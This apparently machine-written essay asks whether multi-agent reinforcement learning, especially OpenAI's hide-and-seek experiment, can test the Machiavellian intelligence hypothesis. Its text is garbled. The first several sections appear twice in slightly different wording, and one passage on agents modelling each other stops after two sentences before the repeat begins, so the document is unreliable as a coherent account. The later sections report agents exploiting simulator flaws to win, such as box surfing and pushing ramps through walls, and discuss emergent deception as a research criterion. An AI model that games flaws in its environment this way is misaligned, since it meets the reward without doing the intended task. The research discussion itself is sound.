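# Social competition in multi-agent reinforcement learning as a test of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

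## The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis and what would count as testing it in machines

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the proposal that primates, and humans above all, evolved their intelligence largely to deal with one another. A group contains rivals as well as partners, and an animal that can outwit its companions stands to gain food, allies and offspring. The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the idea in a 1988 book. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, often as competitors. Experimenters can set up the competition, record every step of it, and compare the results with those from the same system without competition. Such systems could therefore test whether social competition affects ability in the way the hypothesis requires.

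### The argument from clever companions

Byrne (2018) recalls in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* that before the 1980s most researchers took intelligence to be an adaptation to physical problems, such as finding food and noticing danger, and regarded complex societies as a by-product. A few disagreed. In 1953 Michael Chance and Allan Mead cited the manoeuvring of male baboons, and in 1966 Alison Jolly cited lemurs, which are highly social but seemed to her technically inept.

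In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) noted that apes reason inventively in the laboratory, yet he knew of no field report of a chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. He attributed even fishing for termites with a probe, which looks clever, to trial and error or to copying an experienced animal. He reasoned that because natural selection trims surplus capacity, the apes' apparent surplus of intelligence must have some use.

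Humphrey argued that intelligence is useful for social life. A social animal has to work out how others will respond to what it does, using evidence that is ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of the animal's own actions. He compared this to chess, where each move allows several replies and a player has to plan through a branching tree of possibilities. Intelligence escalates, in what Humphrey called a ratchet, because an animal's intellectual rivals belong to its own breeding population. If cleverness brings social success and social success brings offspring, any heritable trait that helps an individual outwit its fellows will spread, and every animal will then face cleverer rivals.

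Something must eventually stop social competition from driving intelligence higher. Humphrey thought the most likely limit was time, because animals would at some point spend so long settling social arguments that they could not feed themselves. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), citing a 1996 review by Byrne, places the limit where anatomy prevents the brain from growing further. Energy is another possible limit. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) reports that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 25 per cent of the body's glucose and 20 per cent of its oxygen.

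The name "Machiavellian" is somewhat misleading. Byrne points out that Machiavelli advised his prince to be friendly and generous for as long as it benefited him, and that the hypothesis covers grooming, alliances and reconciliation after fights as much as deceit. These behaviors all count as Machiavellian because they ultimately benefit the individual or its kin. Humphrey also thought his own chess analogy was incomplete, because social animals partly adopt one another's goals, a tendency he called sympathy.

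The label also covers more than one hypothesis. *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) lists three that Whiten and Byrne drew from Humphrey's essay: that animals in complex societies have cognitive adaptations for coping with them, that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence, and that it selects specifically for better social cognition.

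These have all proved hard to test on animals. Biologists have no agreed measure of intelligence that works across species, so they usually use brain size as a proxy for intelligence and group size as a proxy for social complexity, and the results conflict. Byrne cites many studies in which primates with larger groups have larger brains. Hopper and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that diet predicts relative brain size in primates better than sociality does, and another that group-living woodpeckers have smaller relative brains than solitary ones. But Australian magpies from larger groups do better on cognitive tasks. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that the hypothesis doesn't make clear why any animal would live in a close-knit group if group life mostly means being exploited by its companions. Byrne now thinks the hypothesis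 can't fully explain differences in animal intelligence, though he still regards social challenge as one possible driver.

### Learning by reward, alone and against others

In a postscript on testing, Humphrey called for a laboratory task in which the subject can reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that keep changing, partly because of its own behaviour. He suggested that the subject's partner might be a "social robot" run from a computer. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the subject is a program too.

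A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. The designer defines a reward, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game of backgammon. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more frequent.

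Reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behaviour that the agent already produces, even if only rarely. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses that follow from this. In a small, unchanging world, the agent settles into a routine, generates no new experience and stops learning. In a large world, the useful behaviour may be so elaborate that the agent would almost never produce it by chance, leaving the algorithm nothing to strengthen.

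Self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, avoids part of this difficulty because the opponent is always about the right strength. A beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon through self-play in the 1990s and became the first program to compete with human experts at the game.

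Backgammon and Go are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version McNally and colleagues used, two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator with 1. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In a single round, defection is the best response whatever the other player does, since 7 beats 6 and 2 beats 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is one, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. When the same two players meet many times, each can make its behaviour depend on what the other did before, so memory becomes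 useful.

### The autocurriculum

Leibo and colleagues use an imaginary solitaire version of Go to explain what a second player adds. A lone player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to place stones all along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent who places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes ordinary Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

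They call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Interacting learners create these challenges for one another, without a designer setting them. They use "challenge" to mean a change in how well one policy does relative to others. For example, when one player in a zero-sum game changes strategy, the other player's best response changes too, so the second player has something new to learn. Once the second player has learned it, the first player's strategy may stop working in turn.

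A reinforcement-learning agent normally has to divide its effort between exploiting what it knows and exploring alternatives. In an autocurriculum, it can keep doing what seems best and still encounter new situations, because the other learners keep changing what that is. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". It can get an agent out of a mediocre solution that it would otherwise never leave.

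They distinguish challenges by source. An exogenous challenge comes from outside the learner, as when a rival changes tactics. An endogenous challenge arises inside a collective, from conflict or poor coordination among its members. For example, a village faces an endogenous challenge when it overgrazes its common pasture. If it appoints watchmen to punish the culprits, it faces another, because every villager would rather someone else bore the burden of watching.

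Leibo and colleagues state that Humphrey's theory describes an exogenous autocurriculum, in which individuals need to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy, and cleverer companions demand still cleverer manipulation. This reading is rather narrow. Humphrey proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together, and keeping a group from falling apart is an endogenous challenge by their definition. So experiments with purely competitive games bear on only part of his theory.

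In Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' account of the process, which they call Machiavellian selection, lasting relationships make reciprocity possible, and reciprocity creates opportunities for strategic cheating. Cheating makes it worthwhile to detect cheats, and detection makes it worthwhile to evade detection. An individual that is better at this predicts and controls others more easily and is harder for them to predict, which raises the standard for everyone. They think the process could in principle escalate without limit, but that before language the energy and space a brain requires limited it.

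An early attempt to produce such a ratchet in a computer used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. McNally and colleagues bred populations of 50 small neural networks for 50,000 generations. Every network played every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma or in a repeated snowdrift game, a mixed-motive game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. Fitness was the average payoff minus a penalty for the number of neurons. Selection for more neurons was strongest while cooperation was rising from the level expected in a single round. In the snowdrift game, this selection also grew stronger as networks that responded to their partner's behaviour became more common, the pattern Humphrey described. Some networks cooperated at first and then switched to defection. The result is suggestive, but the networks had only two moves, and the number of neurons measures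 a network's potential for complex behaviour rather than how cleverly it behaved.

### Five claims

The hypothesis is really a bundle, and a training run can support one part of it and undercut another. Five claims seem worth separating.

To support the claim that competition keeps creating new problems, an experiment should keep the physical environment and the rewards fixed and show that when one side changes its behaviour, the other side's policy stops working and the losing side then learns a behaviour it did not have before. Simulated hide-and-seek is the best-known case. It would count against the claim if this exchange stopped after a round or two. It would also count against the claim if a lone agent learned the same behaviours in the same environment, because the problems would then have come from the environment and not from other agents.

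For competition to act as a ratchet, solutions must accumulate. Researchers can test for this by playing the latest agents against earlier generations. If the latest agents beat all of them, skill has built up. If they lose to a long-abandoned strategy, training may have gone in a circle, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. Win rates in self-play don't show whether skill is accumulating, because an agent playing its own copy wins about half the time whether or not it is improving. Dropping a skill is not always a bad sign, though. Leibo and colleagues mention that the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences from human play and later discarded some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

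Agents come to model one another. By this I would not count mere success against opponents, since a fixed habit can win games.

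## The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis and what would count as testing it in machines

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, primates, and humans above all, evolved their intelligence largely to deal with one another. A group contains rivals as well as partners, and an animal that can outwit its companions stands to gain food, allies and offspring. The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the idea in a 1988 book. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, often as competitors. Experimenters can set up the competition, record every step of it and remove it for comparison. They could therefore use these systems to test whether social competition affects ability in the way the hypothesis requires.

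### The argument from clever companions

Byrne (2018) recalls in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* that before the 1980s most researchers thought intelligence was an adaptation to physical problems, such as finding food and noticing danger, and that complex societies were a by-product. A few disagreed. In 1953 Michael Chance and Allan Mead based their case on the manoeuvring of male baboons, and in 1966 Alison Jolly based hers on lemurs, which are highly social but seemed technically inept.

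In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) noted that apes reason inventively in the laboratory, yet he knew of no field report of a chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. Even fishing for termites with a probe, which looks clever, he attributed to trial and error or to copying an experienced animal. He reasoned that because natural selection selects against surplus capacity, the apes' apparently surplus intelligence must have some use.

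Humphrey proposed that social life drove the evolution of intelligence. A social animal has to work out how others will respond to what it does, using evidence that is ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of the animal's own actions. He compared this to chess, where a player plans through a branching tree of moves and possible replies. The demands escalate, in what Humphrey called a ratchet, because an animal's intellectual rivals belong to its own breeding population. If cleverness brings social success and social success brings offspring, any heritable trait that helps an individual outwit its fellows will spread, and then everyone has cleverer fellows to outwit.

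This escalation in intelligence has to stop somewhere. Humphrey thought the likeliest limit was time, because settling a social argument would eventually take longer than the animals could spare. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) cite a 1996 review by Byrne and say the escalation stops when anatomy prevents the brain from growing further. Energy may also be a limit. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 25 per cent of the body's glucose and 20 per cent of its oxygen, according to McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*.

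The name "Machiavellian" is somewhat misleading. Byrne points out that Machiavelli advised his prince to be friendly and generous as long as this benefited him, and that the hypothesis covers grooming, alliances and reconciliation after fights as much as deceit. All of these behaviors ultimately benefit the individual or its kin. Humphrey also thought his own chess analogy was incomplete, because social animals partly adopt one another's goals, a tendency he called sympathy.

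The label also covers more than one hypothesis. *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) lists three that Whiten and Byrne drew from Humphrey's essay: that animals in complex societies have cognitive adaptations for coping with them, that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence, and that it selects for better social cognition specifically.

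Testing any of these on animals has proved hard. Biologists have no agreed measure of intelligence that works across species, so they usually use brain size as a proxy for intelligence and group size as a proxy for social complexity, and the results conflict. Byrne cites numerous studies in which mammals with larger groups have larger brains. Hopper and colleagues cite contrary evidence, including a 2017 finding that diet predicts relative brain size in primates better than sociality does, and another that group-living woodpeckers have smaller relative brains than solitary ones. Yet Australian magpies from larger groups do better on cognitive tasks. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, also object that if group life mostly means exploitation by one's companions, the hypothesis leaves unclear why any animal would live in a close-knit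 group. Byrne now thinks the hypothesis cannot fully explain differences in animal intelligence, but he does not think anyone has shown social challenge to be irrelevant.

### Learning by reward, alone and against others

In a postscript on testing, Humphrey wanted a laboratory task in which the subject can reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that keep changing, partly through its own behaviour. He suggested that the subject's partner might be a "social robot" run from a computer. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the subject is a program too.

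A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. The designer defines a reward, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game of backgammon. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to reward become more frequent.

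Reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behaviour that the agent already produces, even if only rarely. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this. In a small, unchanging world, the agent settles into a routine, generates no new experience and stops learning. In a large world, the useful behaviour may be so elaborate that the agent would almost never produce it by chance, leaving the algorithm nothing to strengthen.

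Self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, avoids part of this difficulty. A copy is always about the right strength, whereas a beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so would never receive a reward to learn from. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon through self-play in the 1990s and was the first program to play competitively with human experts.

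Backgammon and Go are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version McNally and colleagues used, two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In a single round, the best response is to defect whatever the other player does, since 7 beats 6 and 2 beats 1. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. When the same two players meet many times, each can base its behaviour on what the other did before, so memory becomes useful.

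### The autocurriculum

Leibo and colleagues use an imaginary solitaire version of Go to explain what a second player adds. A lone player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to put stones all along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent who places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has kept people busy for millennia.

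They call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, and they define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does relative to others. The learners create these challenges for one another by interacting, without a designer setting them. For example, if one player in a zero-sum game changes strategy, the other player's best response changes too, so the second player has something new to learn. Once it has learned the new response, the first player's strategy may stop working.

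A reinforcement-learning agent normally has to divide its effort between exploiting what it knows and exploring alternatives. In an autocurriculum, it can keep doing what seems best and still meet new situations, because the other learners keep changing which action seems best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". It can move a learner out of a mediocre solution in which it would otherwise have stayed permanently.

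Challenges can be exogenous or endogenous. An exogenous challenge comes from outside the learner, such as a rival changing tactics. An endogenous challenge arises inside a collective, from conflict or poor coordination among its members. For example, a village faces an endogenous challenge when its members overgraze their common pasture. Appointing watchmen to punish the overgrazers creates another, since each villager would rather someone else did the watching.

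Leibo and colleagues describe Humphrey's theory as an exogenous autocurriculum, in which individuals need to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy, and cleverer companions require cleverer manipulation. This reading of Humphrey is rather narrow. He proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together, and keeping a group from falling apart is an endogenous challenge by Leibo and colleagues' own definition. Experiments with purely competitive games therefore bear on only part of his theory.

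Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the process Machiavellian selection and give cooperation a larger role in it. Lasting relationships make reciprocity possible, which creates an opening for strategic cheating. Individuals then benefit from detecting cheats, and cheats benefit from evading detection. Individuals that are better at this predict and control others more easily and are harder to predict themselves, which raises the standard for everyone. They think this process could in principle keep escalating, but that physical and energetic constraints on brain size limited it before language.

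An early attempt to produce such a ratchet in a computer used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. McNally and colleagues evolved populations of 50 small neural networks for 50,000 generations, with ten runs for each of two games. Every network played every other in either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a repeated snowdrift game, a mixed-motive game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Fitness was the average payoff minus a penalty for the number of neurons. Selection for more neurons was strongest as cooperation rose above the level expected in a single round. In the snowdrift game, it also grew as networks that responded to their partner's behaviour became more common, which is the pattern Humphrey described. Some networks cooperated at first and then switched to defection. The result is suggestive, but the networks had only two moves to choose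 from, and the number of neurons measures a network's potential for complex behaviour rather than how intelligently it behaved.

### Five claims

The hypothesis combines five claims. It helps to consider them separately, because a training run can provide evidence for one claim and against another.

One claim to test is that competition keeps creating new problems for agents to solve. To support it, an experiment should hold the physical environment and the rewards fixed and show that when one side changes its behaviour, the other side's policy stops working and the losing side then learns a new behaviour. Simulated hide-and-seek is the best-known case. Evidence against the claim would be that this exchange stops after a round or two, or that a lone agent learns the same behaviours in the same environment. The second result would mean that the problems came from the environment and other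 agents were not needed.

Competition ratchets up skill only if solutions accumulate. Win rates in self-play reveal little about this, since an agent matched with its own copy wins about half the time whether both are improving or merely changing. Matches against older agents are more informative. If the latest agents beat all earlier generations, skill has built up, but if they lose to a long-abandoned strategy, training may have gone in a circle, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. Dropping a skill is not always a bad sign, though. Leibo and colleagues mention that the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences from human play and later discarded some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

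Part of the hypothesis is that agents come to model one another, meaning that they use an internal estimate of another agent's policy, goals or knowledge to choose their own actions. Winning is weak evidence of this, because a fixed habit can win games. The evidence would be stronger if an agent responded differently to two opponents that looked alike but knew different things, or if researchers could find the estimate inside the network and change the agent's actions by altering it. Such modelling may be unnecessary, since Byrne argues that good perception, good memory and fast learning can support most social complexity among animals without any representation of other minds. The species that show signs of such representation, including the great apes and some crows and parrots, are not the ones with the largest groups. If agents kept winning by memory and habit alone, the claim that they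 model one another would fail, but the rest of the hypothesis could survive.

Humphrey believed that an intelligence developed for social life went on to create philosophy and science, so one test is whether the ability carries over to other tasks. In machines, the corresponding result would be that an agent trained against competitors does better on unfamiliar tasks than one given the same amount of training without them. If the agent's skill collapsed outside its original game, that would be evidence against selection for general intelligence. If it coped with new opponents but not with new physical puzzles, the result would fit the version of the hypothesis that is restricted to social cognition.

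One criterion is that deception emerges and benefits the agents that use it. Byrne and Whiten once treated deception as an especially sensitive measure of how much Machiavellian intelligence a species has. Deception counts as emergent only if agents mislead others without being rewarded specifically for it or given examples to copy. To show that it benefits them, they must score higher than similar agents that the experimenters prevent from misleading. Deception could emerge and then stop being useful if opponents quickly learn to ignore false signals. Meeting this criterion would not show that an agent intends to deceive, since behaviour can mislead others to the actor's benefit without any intention behind it.

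### What a result would establish

Experiments that confirmed all five claims would show that competition can produce these abilities, but not that it did so in primates. McNally and colleagues make a similarly modest case for their own model. They argue that verbal arguments and comparisons between species are not enough to weigh the rival explanations, and that a working mechanism helps to show which of them are plausible.

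The Machiavellian account may not be the only plausible one. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares it with an account based on learning from others, and formal evolutionary models of both produce the self-reinforcing dynamics needed to explain the rapid growth of human brains. A simulation in which competition has the predicted effect therefore can't show which account is right. Researchers need evidence about actual primates and their ancestors to decide between them.

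The hypothesis concerns genetic change over generations, while most of the machine experiments concern learning, so comparing them also assumes that the two processes work in similar ways. Leibo and colleagues use one term, "adaptive unit", for an evolving species, a learning agent and a changing society, because they hold that many of the same principles apply to all three. That is a reasonable working assumption, but a positive result in machines supports the hypothesis only to the extent that the assumption is correct.

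Negative results are hard to interpret. An agent may fail to learn anything interesting from its rivals because the learning algorithm is weak or the environment is too simple to reward cleverness. One such failure is therefore weak evidence against the ratchet, but the evidence would become stronger if agents kept failing with better algorithms, richer environments and more varied opponents.

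## How competition set new problems in the hide-and-seek experiment

Researchers at OpenAI published the hide-and-seek experiment in 2019. Their agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, using boxes and ramps although they got no direct reward for using either. Earlier experiments had also made simulated bodies compete under simulated physics, but on a much smaller scale.

### Earlier contests between simulated bodies

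*Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents Sims's 1994 simulations, in which creatures made of rigid blocks competed for control of a cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of it. After eight simulated seconds, each scored more the closer it was to the cube and the farther away its opponent was. The best fifth of each generation survived and reproduced, with mutations to both the body and the network that controlled it. Some lineages evolved to shove the opponent aside, while others swept the cube away with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead switched many times as each species evolved a counter to the other's latest method, while in others one species stayed ahead throughout.

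Most of the creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did. Sims suspected that it was easier for a lineage to adapt over generations than for evolution to produce individuals that adapted during a contest. If he was right, Humphrey's ratchet would be hard to observe in such a simulation, since it is supposed to favour individuals that can adjust to their rivals.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. They trained agents with humanoid and four-legged bodies on four two-player games, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out, with 1,000 points for a win and minus 1,000 for a loss. Humanoid wrestlers developed a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another game, where one humanoid had to stop another from getting past, the blocker learned to raise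 its hand and the runner learned to duck. The agents received no specific reward for head-butting or ducking.

Competition alone could not start this process, because an untrained humanoid cannot stand and would almost never win by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a reward for basic skills such as standing and moving, and phased it out over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. Wrestlers that kept the extra reward throughout learned only to stand and move towards the middle of the ring, and they usually lost to wrestlers that were later rewarded only for winning.

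### The game and the learning algorithm

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave their agents objects to use. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly generated walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, including at least three long ones. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view.

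An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area, a square with 18-metre sides, gets a penalty of 10. Because teammates share a reward, they have to cooperate to compete against the other team.

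The agents learned through self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more probable while discouraging large changes to the policy in one update. Hiders and seekers all used copies of one policy network, which chose each agent's actions using only that agent's observations. A second network, the critic, predicted future reward, and the algorithm used these predictions to estimate whether an action had turned out better than expected. During training, the critic had access to the full state of the arena, including whatever was hidden from the agent.

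### Six stages

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. As the seekers got better at chasing, running became less effective, and the hiders had more to gain from putting something solid in the way. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were using the preparation phase to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. The seekers could not unlock the boxes, so a finished fort kept them out for the rest of the episode.

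Ramps became useful to the seekers once the hiders built forts. Before that, seekers could reach the hiders along the floor and had little reason to touch a ramp, but the only way into a fort of locked boxes was over the top. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in from it. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to prevent this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. They may have learned this quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes.

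Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found a use for a ramp they could not move. They brought an unlocked box to the ramp, climbed the ramp to get onto the box, and rode the box to the fort, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing. This works because agents in the simulator can move themselves even when they are off the ground, and an agent gripping the box beneath it moves the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their fort, so the seekers could no longer surf.

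This last defence only partly worked. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

The claim that competition set new problems depends mainly on the environment's setup staying the same as the strategies changed. The rules and reward were fixed throughout, and the same random generator produced the arenas. Reward alone was not enough to identify the new strategies, so Baker and colleagues also measured how far boxes and ramps moved and counted how many were locked. These measurements shifted as each strategy appeared. They plotted the results of three separate training runs.

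The exchange eventually stopped, however. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the possible strategies in this arena are "inherently bounded" and that agents would probably not go beyond the six stages unless the environment were changed. Six stages is well beyond the one or two rounds that would have counted against the claim, but far short of unlimited escalation.

### What the sequence depended on

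The agents' progress depended heavily on batch size, the amount of experience the algorithm uses to calculate each update to the network. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps, the agents reached ramp defence in 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes, somewhat more than the 110 million total in the stage-by-stage account. Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes required, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Researchers who had tried only those two sizes might have concluded that competition teaches agents nothing in this game.

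The critic's privileged view was just as important. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agent itself could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same computing budget. Agents with separate policy networks, instead of one shared network, also went through all six stages but needed more episodes.

Baker and colleagues also reduced the variety of the arenas step by step, with the following results.

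| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

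One hider and one seeker went through the whole sequence when the arena had random walls. Without walls, the same pair got no further than two stages, and in some of these settings the hiders ran away holding a box as a shield. Baker and colleagues attribute the pattern to variety, which they think makes it easier to discover tool use by chance. But removing the walls also removes something to build against, which could also explain the pattern, and the results in the table don't distinguish the two explanations. Every row includes a learning opponent, so an opponent alone was not enough to produce a long sequence of problems, and the surroundings also had to offer enough ways to respond.

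The rules of the competition also affected which strategies emerged. In one variant, the seekers collected food and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes, rather than build a large fort around the food as the researchers had hoped. In another variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food that disappeared and reappeared elsewhere within a central square. They learned to build a fort around the whole square when its sides were a fifth of the arena's length, but when the sides were a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

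### Could curiosity have produced the same behaviour?

The nearest Baker and colleagues came to testing whether the opponents were necessary was a comparison with intrinsic motivation, in which an agent earns reward for novelty. In their simplest version, an agent entering state *S* received

0.1 / √*N*(*S*),

where *N*(*S*) is the number of times that the agent's copy of the program had counted that state. A state seen once is worth 0.1 and a state seen a hundred times is worth 0.01, so the agent does best by seeking out unfamiliar situations.

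The result depended on how the researchers defined a state. When it included only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved around a lot and handled the boxes consistently. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or used the full set of observations with one to three agents, movement dropped considerably, especially that of the boxes. The fuller descriptions allow so many distinct states that an agent can find new ones without doing anything interesting. Random network distillation, a more elaborate novelty method, did only slightly better with the full observations. The researchers therefore had to choose which features of the world the curious agents should explore, whereas the hide-and-seek agents needed no such help.

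This comparison is good evidence that competition directed exploration towards the boxes and ramps. It is weaker as a control for the Machiavellian claim, because the curious agents had a different reward and no reason to build a fort. A better control would pit hiders against competent seekers that had stopped learning. If those hiders still learned to build forts, a difficult opponent would be enough to explain that step, and the opponent's learning would matter only for later steps.

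### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything in hide-and-seek that was useful elsewhere. They devised five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, and compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents pretrained by the counting method and agents starting from random networks.

Three of the tasks tested memory and cognition. In object counting, the agent watched six boxes slide behind walls to its left or right, and a small added network was trained to predict from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. In lock and return, the agent had to find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to where it started. In sequential lock, it had to discover the order in which four boxes could be locked, using ramps to get between rooms. The other two tasks tested manipulation. In one, the agent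 had to place boxes on marked sites, and in the other it had to build a shelter around a cylinder.

Pretraining on hide-and-seek helped slightly in lock and return, sequential lock and the marked-site task. In object counting, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than those trained by the counting method. In shelter construction, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly. The shelter result most weakens any claim of general skill, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters.

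The researchers also gave the same tests to agents from each of the six stages. Performance in lock and return rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first. Agents from the first stage were best at object counting, and performance then declined. On the manipulation tasks, agents that had never used a tool in hide-and-seek did about as well as those from later stages. So the agents seem to have developed some memory for places through the contest, but their skill with boxes did not transfer beyond the situations in which they had learned it.

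Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's representations of its skills were entangled, so further training could not easily isolate one and reuse it. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) makes a related criticism of autocurricula that generate ever harder environments, arguing that they produce a series of more complex behaviours but not a small set of basic skills that an agent could combine into new ones. The shelter result fits this criticism well, though later experiments on generalisation have used far more varied training than a single game.

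### Tool use, simulator flaws and deception

People often describe the hide-and-seek agents as cunning, which conflates three different things. One is tool use, which the agents clearly showed. They moved objects to particular places because of what those objects then allowed or prevented, although they received no reward for handling them. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes each successive stage as requiring more sophisticated cooperation and tool use.

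That description suits the first four stages better than the last two, which came from a flaw in the simulator. Box surfing worked because the program let an agent push itself along without standing on anything. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, describes other flaws that the agents found. An early version of the arena had no boundary, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever, and they always won. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Sims had seen similar behaviour 25 years earlier, and his film includes outtakes of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

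The learning algorithm treats a flaw in the simulated physics the same way as an intended law. Box surfing gave the hiders a new problem, just as ramps had, so it is equally good evidence that competition creates new problems. It is poor evidence of the kind of tool use that animal researchers study, because no animal could do it.

The endless arena also shows that a strategy with no possible counter ends the sequence, because the losing side can learn nothing that would help. The designers had to add walls and a penalty for leaving before the contest could continue. An autocurriculum doesn't need a designer to set each challenge, but in this experiment designers still had to keep removing strategies that would have ended it.

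Third, Baker and colleagues do not report any deception. Hiding deprives a seeker of information, but to deceive the seeker, a hider would have to make it act on something false, for example by building an empty fort to draw it away from the real one. Hiders may have had little reason to do this, since a locked fort keeps seekers out even when they know who is inside.

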